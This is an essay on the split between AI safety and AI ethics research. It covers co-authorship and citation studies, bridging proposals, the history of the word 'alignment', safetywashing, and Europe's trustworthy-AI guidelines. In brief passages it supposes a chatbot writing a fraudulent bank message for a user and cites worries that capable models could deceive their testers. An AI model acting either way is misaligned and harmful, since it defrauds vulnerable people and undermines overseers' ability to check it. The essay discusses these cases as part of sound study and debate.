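
In the network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields. It is odd that over four-fifths of collaborations would stay within one field if half of the researchers work in both.

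Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own definitions this can't be right. If someone who had used only safety keywords wrote a paper with someone who had used only ethics keywords, the paper would have to contain at least one keyword. That keyword would count for both authors, making at least one of them mixed. Two "pure" authors from opposite fields can therefore never share a paper, so homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%.

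Roytburg and Miller almost certainly put each mixed author on the side that person leaned towards, because their percentages fit together without a separate mixed group. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% join two safety researchers, and the matching figure for ethics is 68.2%. If 469 of every 1,000 links join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields, the result is exactly these two percentages and the overall 83.1%, with no links left over. The same arithmetic works, within rounding, for all ten sets of homophily figures they published. If they did sort mixed authors this way, the 83.1% measures how often two co-authors lean the same way, and someone who leans slightly towards safety counts the same as someone who writes only about safety.

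Some of the matching is also automatic. Two people who write a safety paper together both get its keywords, and if each has only one other paper, the shared one is half of each person's record. They will probably be classified on the same side even if neither cares which field a co-author comes from. Both null models remove this connection, so the real figure would be higher than theirs even if researchers had no such preference.

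Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that shared an author. This is a fairer test because each paper's label depends only on its own text. The divide also appears in this network but is milder, with 71.2% of links joining papers from the same field, compared with about half if the labels were random.

The 83.1% overstates how little the fields collaborate, but the 51% figure for mixed authors probably also overstates how many people work in both. The safety keywords include "explainability" and "testing", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "copyright", so someone with nine safety papers who once wrote about "transparency" counts as mixed.

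### The people in the middle

According to Roytburg and Miller's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals.

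But when they assigned the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Co-authorship networks tend to have a few prolific people in the middle, and most chains run through them whatever the people at the two ends work on. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily to 90.7%, which is a better sign that these people matter.

The distances between the fields are also fairly small. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

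### Who discusses whom

Researchers can argue with each other's work without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers in each field write about the other. They counted all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018 as AI ethics and compared them with 1,780 safety papers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, or how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and on integration, or how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low gives four modes.

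| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Altogether, 95.4% of the papers fall under disengagement. In the coexistence papers, researchers set the two fields' concerns side by side without examining how they fit together. In the bridging papers, they discuss the disagreements openly and try to build something both fields can use. In the confrontation papers, they reject the other field's account of the problem, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

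Three-quarters of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. The safety papers that do mention ethics usually do so in passing. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. This fits the history of the dispute, in which people in ethics felt that a richer rival had taken their place. Still, there have been only 26 confrontational ethics papers since 2018, and the dispute that was so prominent in the spring of 2023 hardly appears in the research literature.

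The scores are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was at first mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also means the higher figures are not an independent check. In addition, only 100 of the 272 papers were ones the model had marked as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of all the papers it marked that way, it missed about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging group. Such an error would not change the general picture, but it could change the number of bridging papers.

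### Where the fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields engage each other most directly over value alignment. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. The pattern is similar for methods that learn what people want and reward a system accordingly. In bridging papers, researchers typically apply a technique from safety to a question from ethics, such as whose values a system should follow. Their opponents doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

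The two fields have almost no contact over technical robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. A fifth of disengaged papers deal with it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontation papers do. Researchers who discuss the other field tend to cite discrimination as a danger more often than their disengaged colleagues but work on methods for reducing it less often, though these differences are too small to be statistically reliable.

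### What the counts leave out

Both studies choose their papers by label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count everything at two conferences as ethics, so their sample misses papers on biased algorithms from general machine-learning conferences. They also leave out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields. Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work. A different way of choosing papers could have placed more researchers between the two fields.

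Silence is also weak evidence of hostility, because a researcher who finds a new way to inspect the inside of a neural network may have no reason to discuss hiring law. Neither study gives the same figure for other neighbouring fields, such as computer security and privacy, so we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, 77 of whom identified with more than one type of research (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative). Technical researchers worked across disciplines least often. These categories don't match the division between safety and ethics. Most participants also came through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so they were probably more open to joint work than most researchers.

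Co-authorship is different from political alliance, and this difference matters most for a coalition. Civil rights lawyers and union organisers rarely publish at machine-learning conferences, so neither study can show whether they would support the same bill as a safety researcher. People from both camps backed the EU's AI Act without having written papers together, and two co-authors may disagree completely about regulation.

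### Proposals to bring the fields together

Academics have been trying to close the gap since before the open letters of 2023. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake and gave each side a practical reason to read the other's work. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's problems because today's policies and working relationships could shape what happens later. People working on today's problems, in turn, could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. As they present it, the argument appeals only to self-interest, so nobody has to decide which danger is larger. But it does little to reduce the two sides' competition for grants.

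Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted researchers to stop sorting themselves into two camps. They replaced the single distinction with four scales:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are
- how far into the future their effects reach
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they might be

A researcher could study, for example, how today's data collection might change attitudes to privacy for generations. People who think in terms of two camps easily overlook this subject because it combines current systems with distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research in roughly this area.

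They also show how the idea of two camps leads people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. In their view, the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. The four scales would help in a case like this, but they would have helped less in March 2023, when the critics of the pause letter understood its drafters well enough and disagreed with them about whom to blame.

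### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular action without settling that disagreement. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

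Stix and Maas suggest several AI policies that people with different concerns could support. Some people want researchers to take more care over what they publish because criminals might misuse it or vulnerable people might suffer. Others fear the open development of much more advanced systems. Both groups could support the same rules on publication. Limits on tools that secretly steer people's opinions could appeal both to critics of commercial surveillance and to those who fear that one generation might impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas also mention military AI, where activists and lawyers with different concerns were already working together.

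Stix and Maas take their evidence that unity helps from other technologies. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences remained in close agreement on concrete goals, won over officials and helped prepare for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Stix and Maas contrast these cases with the public fight between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over nanotechnology, which they consider a missed chance to promote responsible development. Three cases cannot show that unity caused the different outcomes, and the interests at stake also differed. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both had reasons to limit an expensive arms race, whatever the scientists did.

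Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements they propose may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. Two sides that settle quickly on one policy may also stop talking before they find one they would both prefer. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". The two sides would then have stopped arguing about their principles without gaining a policy. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to cover something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

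Their advice helps explain why the pause letter failed to win over critics who shared some of its demands but not its reasons. A list of demands without the reasons might have won more support, though the critics also distrusted the organisation that would have collected their signatures.

### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to start with research problems and leave aside the harder task of reconciling communities or moral outlooks. As an example of conflicting safeguards, they cite other researchers' finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias the models against marginalised groups. A safety team could therefore make a system worse by an ethics team's standards without noticing. Researchers in both fields also want to know what a test of an AI system can prove, and they complain that popular tests do not measure what people think they measure.

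Roytburg and Miller propose a shared test in which a system must both resist attempts to trick it into harmful behaviour and treat different groups fairly. They also want ethics researchers to audit models for bias using safety researchers' techniques for looking inside them. Proposals like these seem more promising than a general call for unity, because researchers can take part without changing fields or accepting anyone's view of extinction. They would improve research, but there is little reason to expect them to create a political coalition on their own.

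### An association with both words in its name

The most ambitious attempt to unite the fields is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, chaired the steering committee that began work on it in May 2024, after the British summit on AI safety. It became a registered non-profit that November, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton gave a remote keynote at its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025. The organisers closed with a ten-point call to action, timed for just before a summit of governments in the same city, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers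 from 65 countries came to the second conference in 2026.

The association has attracted people from both camps. CDAC Network says the association has more than 2,000 members and that its community committee includes Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, recommended a grant of $1.85 million to the association in February 2025 and another of $1.95 million in July 2026. Mitchell therefore helps guide an organisation funded partly by the group whose letter she criticised. She may be involved because the new name covers her work, or because she thinks the organisation is useful under any name.

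The association has attracted both kinds of researcher, but they do not yet work together much. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at its second conference, point out that the call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another felt that the attempt to bridge the fields had not quite worked that year. These are only two opinions about a very young organisation, but they describe something close to compartmentalized coexistence, in which people attend the same conference under a shared name but go to different sessions.

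### Reasons to stay apart

Keeping the fields separate has advantages that a merger could destroy. Researchers in AI ethics often study affected people directly, through interviews and fieldwork, while safety researchers more often run technical experiments on models. Each method finds things the other would miss. Stix and Maas want more cooperation, but they say that the communities should not fully merge and that variety is generally good for research. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues also did not want the fields to "flatten their differences completely".

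A merger would also be unequal. If the safety side brings most of the money, its members may choose what the joint field studies, and bias researchers could end up with a small programme inside someone else's organisation, like the Sierra Club's environmental justice staff. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that confrontation can be useful when it shows whose evidence counts and how funders influence the debate. People are less likely to raise these issues about an organisation that pays them.

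If the two fields stay apart, a conflict between safeguards may go unstudied because researchers in each field leave it to the other, and safety researchers may spend years rediscovering what ethics researchers already know. Joint projects can deal with much of this without merging the fields. Separation can also help in politics. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who distrust each other both tell a legislator that outside experts should test AI systems before release, the legislator has better evidence than if both worked at one institute with one donor.

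## "Alignment" as a word with several meanings

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other most directly over value alignment, but writers often mean different things by "alignment". Some mean that an AI does good. Others mean that it tries to do what its user wants, that it follows its developer's rules, or that it will not take over the world. The term started with a few people worried about superintelligence, and within ten years companies were using it for a routine stage in building a chatbot.

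### From "friendly" to "aligned"

Eliezer Yudkowsky first called the goal "Friendly AI". *What is Friendly AI?* (May 2001), a short introduction, defines it as an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". Yudkowsky (2001) developed the idea in a book-length work that June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wanted programmers to aim for behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, not to copy human friendship, and he admitted that twenty futurists would describe such behaviour in twenty different ways. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, so obeying them would not be enough.

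The name was awkward because "friendly" leads most people to imagine machines with human feelings, and much of the short introduction warns readers against doing so.

Stuart Russell used a better word in November 2014, when he replied to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on Edge, a website for essays by scientists. Lanier, a computer scientist, had compared the fear of superintelligent machines to a religion. Russell replied that the danger did not depend on a myth. He argued that a very capable machine will pursue exactly the goal its designers wrote down, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and that this goal may not match what people value. He wanted researchers to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". On 8 December, CSER, a research centre that Russell advised, publicised his argument in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

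Russell's version applied to ordinary machines as well as to superintelligence. In another essay for Edge, he gave household robots and self-driving cars as a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that this person likes coffee, without wanting coffee itself. He thought companies would have solid economic reasons to solve the problem, and that moral philosophy would become "a key industry sector".

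The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, changed its vocabulary around the same time. An employee later recalled that drafts of its research plan used "Friendly AI" in late October and "aligned AI" by 20 November, and that Russell had suggested the new term. (Russell later said he had not coined it, and two researchers had written about "value alignment" in 2002 to little notice.) On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI dropped "value" because its staff did not want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem.

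### A broad definition and a narrow one

People in this community soon disagreed about how much the word covered. The entry *AI alignment*, first published on the online encyclopedia Arbital by early 2017, defines alignment as research on building advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". It compares the task to pointing a rocket in the right direction. It avoids "control problem", which can sound as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way. It also treats "AI safety" as too weak a term, since engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because not falling down is part of what it means to build a bridge.

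Almost anyone could claim to be working on alignment under that definition. Someone who made an AI better at diplomacy, so that it did not start a war by accident, would qualify.

On 7 April 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them is aligned but mistaken. By December, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) reported that Christiano's definition had gained some following but that the field still had no single accepted one. Christiano also used the word more broadly in *AI alignment topics*, an undated funding notice that defined alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests" and offered to pay for work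 on existential risk.

The people on both sides of this disagreement feared catastrophe, so "alignment" also came to identify their community. In 2018 they opened the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research. Quanta Magazine (2020) used the phrase "AI alignment problem" for general readers, with Russell as its best-known expert.

### How the word entered the industry

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, gave companies a reason to care about alignment. It predicted the next piece of text and did not follow instructions. A user could get it to translate "Apple" into French by typing a list of English fruits with their French names and ending with "Apple", but had to think of that trick first. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls that alignment techniques turned such a model into a product anyone could use. Problems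 that he and others had worked on for years, while most AI researchers dismissed them, became central to the field almost overnight.

Developers usually align a model by having people compare two answers to the same request, then training the model to produce the kind of answer these raters prefer. The company normally tells the raters what to look for. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. OpenAI wrote detailed guidelines for reviewers on how ChatGPT should deal with political controversy, and Google researchers defined "safety" for a chatbot using objectives from Google's AI principles. In this sense, an aligned model follows instructions and avoids saying what its developer considers offensive.

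Some researchers now defend this more modest aim openly. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak published on his blog Windows on Theory in January 2025, argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" rather than "loving humanity". Barak works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001 would not be aligned in Barak's sense, because it would overrule its programmers when they were wrong about what was right.

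### One harmful order

Suppose a man tells a chatbot to write a text message that seems to come from his elderly neighbour's bank, so that she will send him her password. The chatbot writes a convincing one.

| Sense of "aligned" | Standard | Does the chatbot count as aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | What the person giving the order wants | Yes. It tried to do what the man wanted, and succeeded. |
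| The developer's policy | The rules the company wants it to follow | No, if the rules forbid help with fraud. Yes, if they allow it. |
| Human values | What people value, on some account of which people count | No. Almost everyone but the man would object. |
| Avoiding takeover | Whether the AI would seize power or escape human control | Unclear. The chatbot resisted nobody and pursued no plan of its own, so the order hardly tests this. |

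If the chatbot had refused, it would have failed the man but satisfied a developer that forbids fraud. Companies want chatbots to obey some requests and refuse others, so they can't rely on the first sense alone. The third sense is easy to apply to fraud but much harder to apply when people disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should help someone plan an assisted death. The last row matters most to people who fear extinction. If a company shows that its chatbot nearly always refuses to write fraudulent messages, they still learn little about what a far more capable system would do.

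Some researchers would also call it a failure of alignment when an AI obeys a user who wants to build a more dangerous AI, while others would say that alignment succeeded but the outcome was bad. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes two words to prevent this confusion. "Aimability" means making an AI do what someone intends, good or bad, so the chatbot that helped the fraudster was highly aimable. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes.

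### Respectability and precision

Some researchers have changed labels without changing their work. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (Krueger, 2026) gives an insider's account of several such changes. Krueger wrote the essay in spring 2026, probably in April, when he had committed to blogging daily. He teaches at the University of Montreal, was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute and started Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI.

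In his account, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their field more respectable by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the British institute, accepted the label "AI safety" for himself but not "AI existential safety". Others had popularised the longer name because "AI safety" no longer conveyed their worry about extinction. "Alignment" was useful for the same reason. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that it was more specific than "AI safety" and had overtaken it as a name for technical work on existential risk.

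Five years later the associations had partly reversed. A researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite in 2021. Companies had since made alignment an ordinary engineering job, while many people were again using "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction. One remark from an unnamed person can't show how common the attitude is, but it fits the earlier history, in which a label became respectable once it covered ordinary engineering and then no longer singled out the people who had introduced it.

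The choice of term also depends on the audience. *Branding*, a forum post by someone who prefers "AGI safety", observes that engineers, politicians and military leaders nod when they hear "safety", because safety engineering is familiar to them, but don't know what "AI alignment" means when they first hear it. "Safety" also covers work that isn't really alignment, such as keeping an AI isolated from the outside world. So a researcher might reasonably use "alignment" in a technical paper and "safety" in a meeting with a minister.

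### Who gives the word its meaning

Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" resembles what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that rallies different groups because it has no fixed meaning. Powerful groups can then present their own meaning of such a word as everyone's. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but the papers that Kirk and colleagues cite refer variously to people's standards, wants, motives, goals, intentions, expectations and norms of communication. Even papers about preferences differ over whether these are the preferences people state, reveal by their choices, or would have under ideal conditions.

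The word "alignment" can stay vague only until somebody collects data. A developer then has to decide which behaviour counts and how to measure it, which in practice means deciding whose opinion counts. Kirk and colleagues want developers to state openly whether raters simply pick the better answer or judge named traits, such as honesty, and whether the developer imposes a single definition of each trait or lets raters use their own. These choices affect how a developer treats disagreement. If two raters disagree about an offensive joke, a developer trying to teach one policy has a problem that better guidelines might fix, while a developer trying to learn what different people find offensive has a result. Researchers in one early project took both views, calling judgements of summaries "subjective" and, on the same page, treating differences between raters as "noise".

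"Alignment" has some meaning, so calling it "empty" goes a little too far. Nobody would call a chatbot more aligned for running faster, and once a company has written its guidelines, the word has a fairly exact meaning inside that company. The more serious complaint is that outsiders had no part in choosing that meaning. An OpenAI team led by Long Ouyang, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledged part of this problem when it called designing a transparent alignment process "one of the biggest open questions".

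The evidence that companies captured "alignment" is stronger than for many labels, since they demonstrably changed what counted as aligned. In 2014 MIRI reserved the word for smarter-than-human systems with beneficial goals. By 2023 it covered how a chatbot discusses elections under rules that one firm had written. But people who feared catastrophe brought the word with them when they took jobs at the companies, so outsiders did not simply seize it. OpenAI had a dedicated alignment team.

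### A mild word for serious harm

Critics of the word also object to its tone. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* warns that "misalignment" can be a euphemism for harms. For example, calling a hiring program "misaligned" can make its rejection of Black applicants sound like a technical fault rather than possible illegal discrimination.

Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, complained that Silicon Valley's focus on alignment leaves out bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. This criticism fits the older, narrower sense of the word better than it fits what companies later did, since Krueger notes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment work on language models. The point about workers applies to every sense in the table. A chatbot could satisfy its user, its developer and most of the public, and pose no threat of takeover, even if the people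 who rated its answers were paid very little.

People who fear extinction find the word too comforting for a different reason. Krueger objects that when developers call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems so to them. Because they train the model by trial and error instead of programming its goals, they can't easily check what goals it has learned. Today's models still misbehave, so talk of "solving" alignment hides the question of how much misbehaviour is acceptable, which nobody can answer yet. Methods that work on current models may fail on a much more capable one that can deceive its testers. Even a perfectly aligned AI has to be aligned with somebody, and if that is a company seeking profit or a group planning a coup, everyone else may be worse off. Krueger points out that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is.

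Snoswell and Krueger disagree about which dangers deserve the most attention, but both think the word "alignment" makes it easier to overlook what companies are doing. Neither has shown that companies would have behaved differently if people had used a harsher term.

### What a loose word made possible

The looseness of the word "alignment" also helped people cooperate. One reader of Russell's 2014 essay predicted that a firm running stock-trading software would have little use for an institute concerned with the "friendliness" of AI, but would gladly hear about keeping a program's goals intact while it modified itself, even though the research could be identical. The prediction was roughly right about companies, though they became involved because of chatbots rather than trading programs.

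Academic researchers have also come to use "alignment" broadly. In July 2025, Language Log's *Alignment* reproduced a call for papers for a special track on alignment at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The track's topics included superintelligence, defences against malicious users, regulation, the fair distribution of risks, and ways for affected communities to help choose the values that AI systems follow. Researchers who study loss of control and researchers who study public participation could both submit papers without agreeing on the main danger. A Language Log reader commented that the people who deploy the systems are the ones who need aligning.

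It is harder to say how much of this cooperation the word caused. Companies would have trained their models to follow instructions whatever the work was called, because few customers wanted a model that didn't. The word may have mattered more for people who feared extinction. The problem they had been describing for years now had the same name as a commercial one, which probably made it easier for them to find jobs, funding and an audience.

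"Alignment" has brought together machine-learning researchers, some philosophers and ethicists, and the companies that employ many of them. Unions and civil rights groups have less reason to join, because the word draws attention to how a machine behaves rather than to who owns it or decides to use it. "Alignment" is also a weak policy demand, because everyone in the table's four rows could support a law requiring AI to be "aligned" but would disagree about what the law required once an official had to enforce it.

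### Safetywashing

A related complaint about measurement is "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. Critics make a similar charge of "ethics washing" against companies that publish ethical principles and carry on as before.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the complaint by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. On many of the benchmarks, models that were more capable or trained with more computing power scored higher. On a quiz meant to measure whether a chatbot tells the truth, for example, a larger model may score higher because it knows more facts, even if it is just as willing to deceive. Its developer could still advertise the higher score as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to define safety by goals they can measure separately from general ability.

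This rule is sensible for deciding what to fund, since companies will make their models more capable anyway, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe. If a more capable medical chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers, patients benefit, whatever caused the improvement. The charge of safetywashing is strongest when a company uses such an improvement to suggest that it has dealt with deception or loss of control.

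*The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critique in The Gradient, had already made a similar point about the word itself, arguing that people who said they were preventing human extinction were really "building a product that people will pay for". Some people in the safety camp have since made the same criticism of their own side. One forum post warns colleagues that they may be doing product safety while believing they are working on existential risk. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the community, uses the name "pragmatic alignment" for people who made arguments about how to steer advanced AI well but almost never objected when others misused those arguments. It connects this silence to a wider reluctance, until recently, to criticise the companies building such systems.

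## "Responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" as labels shared with industry

Companies adopted the label "alignment" years after others had chosen it, but they helped write the documents that defined "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". Nobody openly argues against making AI responsible or trustworthy, so a bank, a ministry and a consumer group can all sign a statement with either word in the title. Critics who sign get a hearing from people with power over the technology, but they may have to drop any demands a company would refuse.

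### "Responsible innovation" as a precedent

European science policy had already applied the word "responsible" to technology in general. By the time anyone can show that a new technology does harm, companies have often invested too much in it to change course easily. Scholars proposed "responsible innovation" as a middle path between waiting for that evidence and holding a technology back until it looks safe. *Towards an alignment of activities, aspirations and stakeholders for responsible innovation* (2016) lists four things these scholars ask innovators to do: anticipate consequences, question their own assumptions, include other people and respond to what they learn.

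The European Union adopted a longer phrase, "responsible research and innovation". A 2014 declaration in Rome applied it to public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. People who had worked separately on bioethics and open science now shared a heading, which the 2016 article compares to Rip and Voß's ever-expanding umbrella.

The same article criticizes responsible innovation for being mostly about procedure. Its supporters rarely settle what the innovation is for or who has to do what, so a self-interested group could take over a consultation and use it against people who aren't represented. The article proposes tying the procedure to principles of sustainability. A scientist can call a project responsible after holding a public workshop, but a workshop won't meet a spending target like the one politicians wanted for risk research in Dutch nanotechnology.

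### Agreement on the words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents that set out principles for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had issued 19, government agencies 18 and a federation of unions one. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all 84, and organisations that used the same word often wanted different things.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What some wanted | What others wanted |
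|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Audits (mainly data protection offices and non-profits) | Technical solutions (mostly companies) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Less bias in data and systems | A right to challenge decisions and get redress |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Safer design | Outside oversight and clear liability |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountable developers or designers | Accountable institutions or a whole industry |
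| Privacy | 47 | Technical methods, such as collecting less data | New or adapted laws |

The phrase "responsible AI" was common, but the documents rarely defined responsibility, and they disagreed about whether an AI system itself could be accountable. Some principles also conflict. Reducing bias may require larger and more varied collections of personal data, while protecting privacy calls for giving people more control over their data. A company that promises both hasn't said which it will prioritise when they conflict.

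Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement about trust. Several documents, especially from companies, recommended building public trust through education, while a few warned that trust could reduce scrutiny of the people who make AI. A campaigner who wants the public to be more suspicious of face recognition will not find "trustworthy AI" a natural label for that work.

### The European expert group

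In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI and advise on policy and investment. In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member of the group, counted 52 experts, with 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He counted only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted trade associations as industry, which brought the industry total to 26, or half the group. The membership changed, but in an official answer to Parliament, Breton (2022) still counted 23 from industry in a final group of 50.

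The Commission originally planned to have more people from civil society and fewer from companies in its AI ethics group, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. At least nine of the academics and civil society members came from institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Two academics with such ties, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, said the money had not influenced their advice. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher who has compared the industry's lobbying to that of tobacco companies, said funding can have an influence without changing anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund.

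Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The December 2018 draft called such uses "critical concerns" instead.

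Metzinger lost this argument, so his account needs support from others. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also blamed industry and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, got the term removed. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* quotes a public comment on the draft from Microsoft, which belonged to DigitalEurope, praising the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". The comment shows that industry liked the change, but not who caused it. Bonefeld-Dahl said that the group's work had been balanced and that Europe needed to avoid misuse without stopping innovation.

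A section on long-term risks was also reduced to a footnote. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently, or might become conscious, which he considered very unlikely but worth mentioning. This time the strongest objections came from academics. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The guidelines everyone could accept therefore lacked both the bans that opponents of surveillance wanted and the warnings that AI safety researchers would have wanted. This is likely to happen in any group that needs every member to sign the final document, because anyone who can credibly threaten to leave can get something removed.

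### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. It differs from safetywashing, which concerns how companies present technical progress. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that reliable AI would help an untrustworthy company behave badly more effectively. He thought the phrase's real purpose was to develop markets, with ethics as decoration.

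In the same op-ed, he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and two years later he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right. The idea was that if people could not trust American and Chinese technology, Europe might compete by selling technology they could trust. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) finds the same hope in the expert group's draft, which treated ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI". This helps explain why the label suited business. eco (2019), an association of internet companies, welcomed the guidelines on the day they came out.

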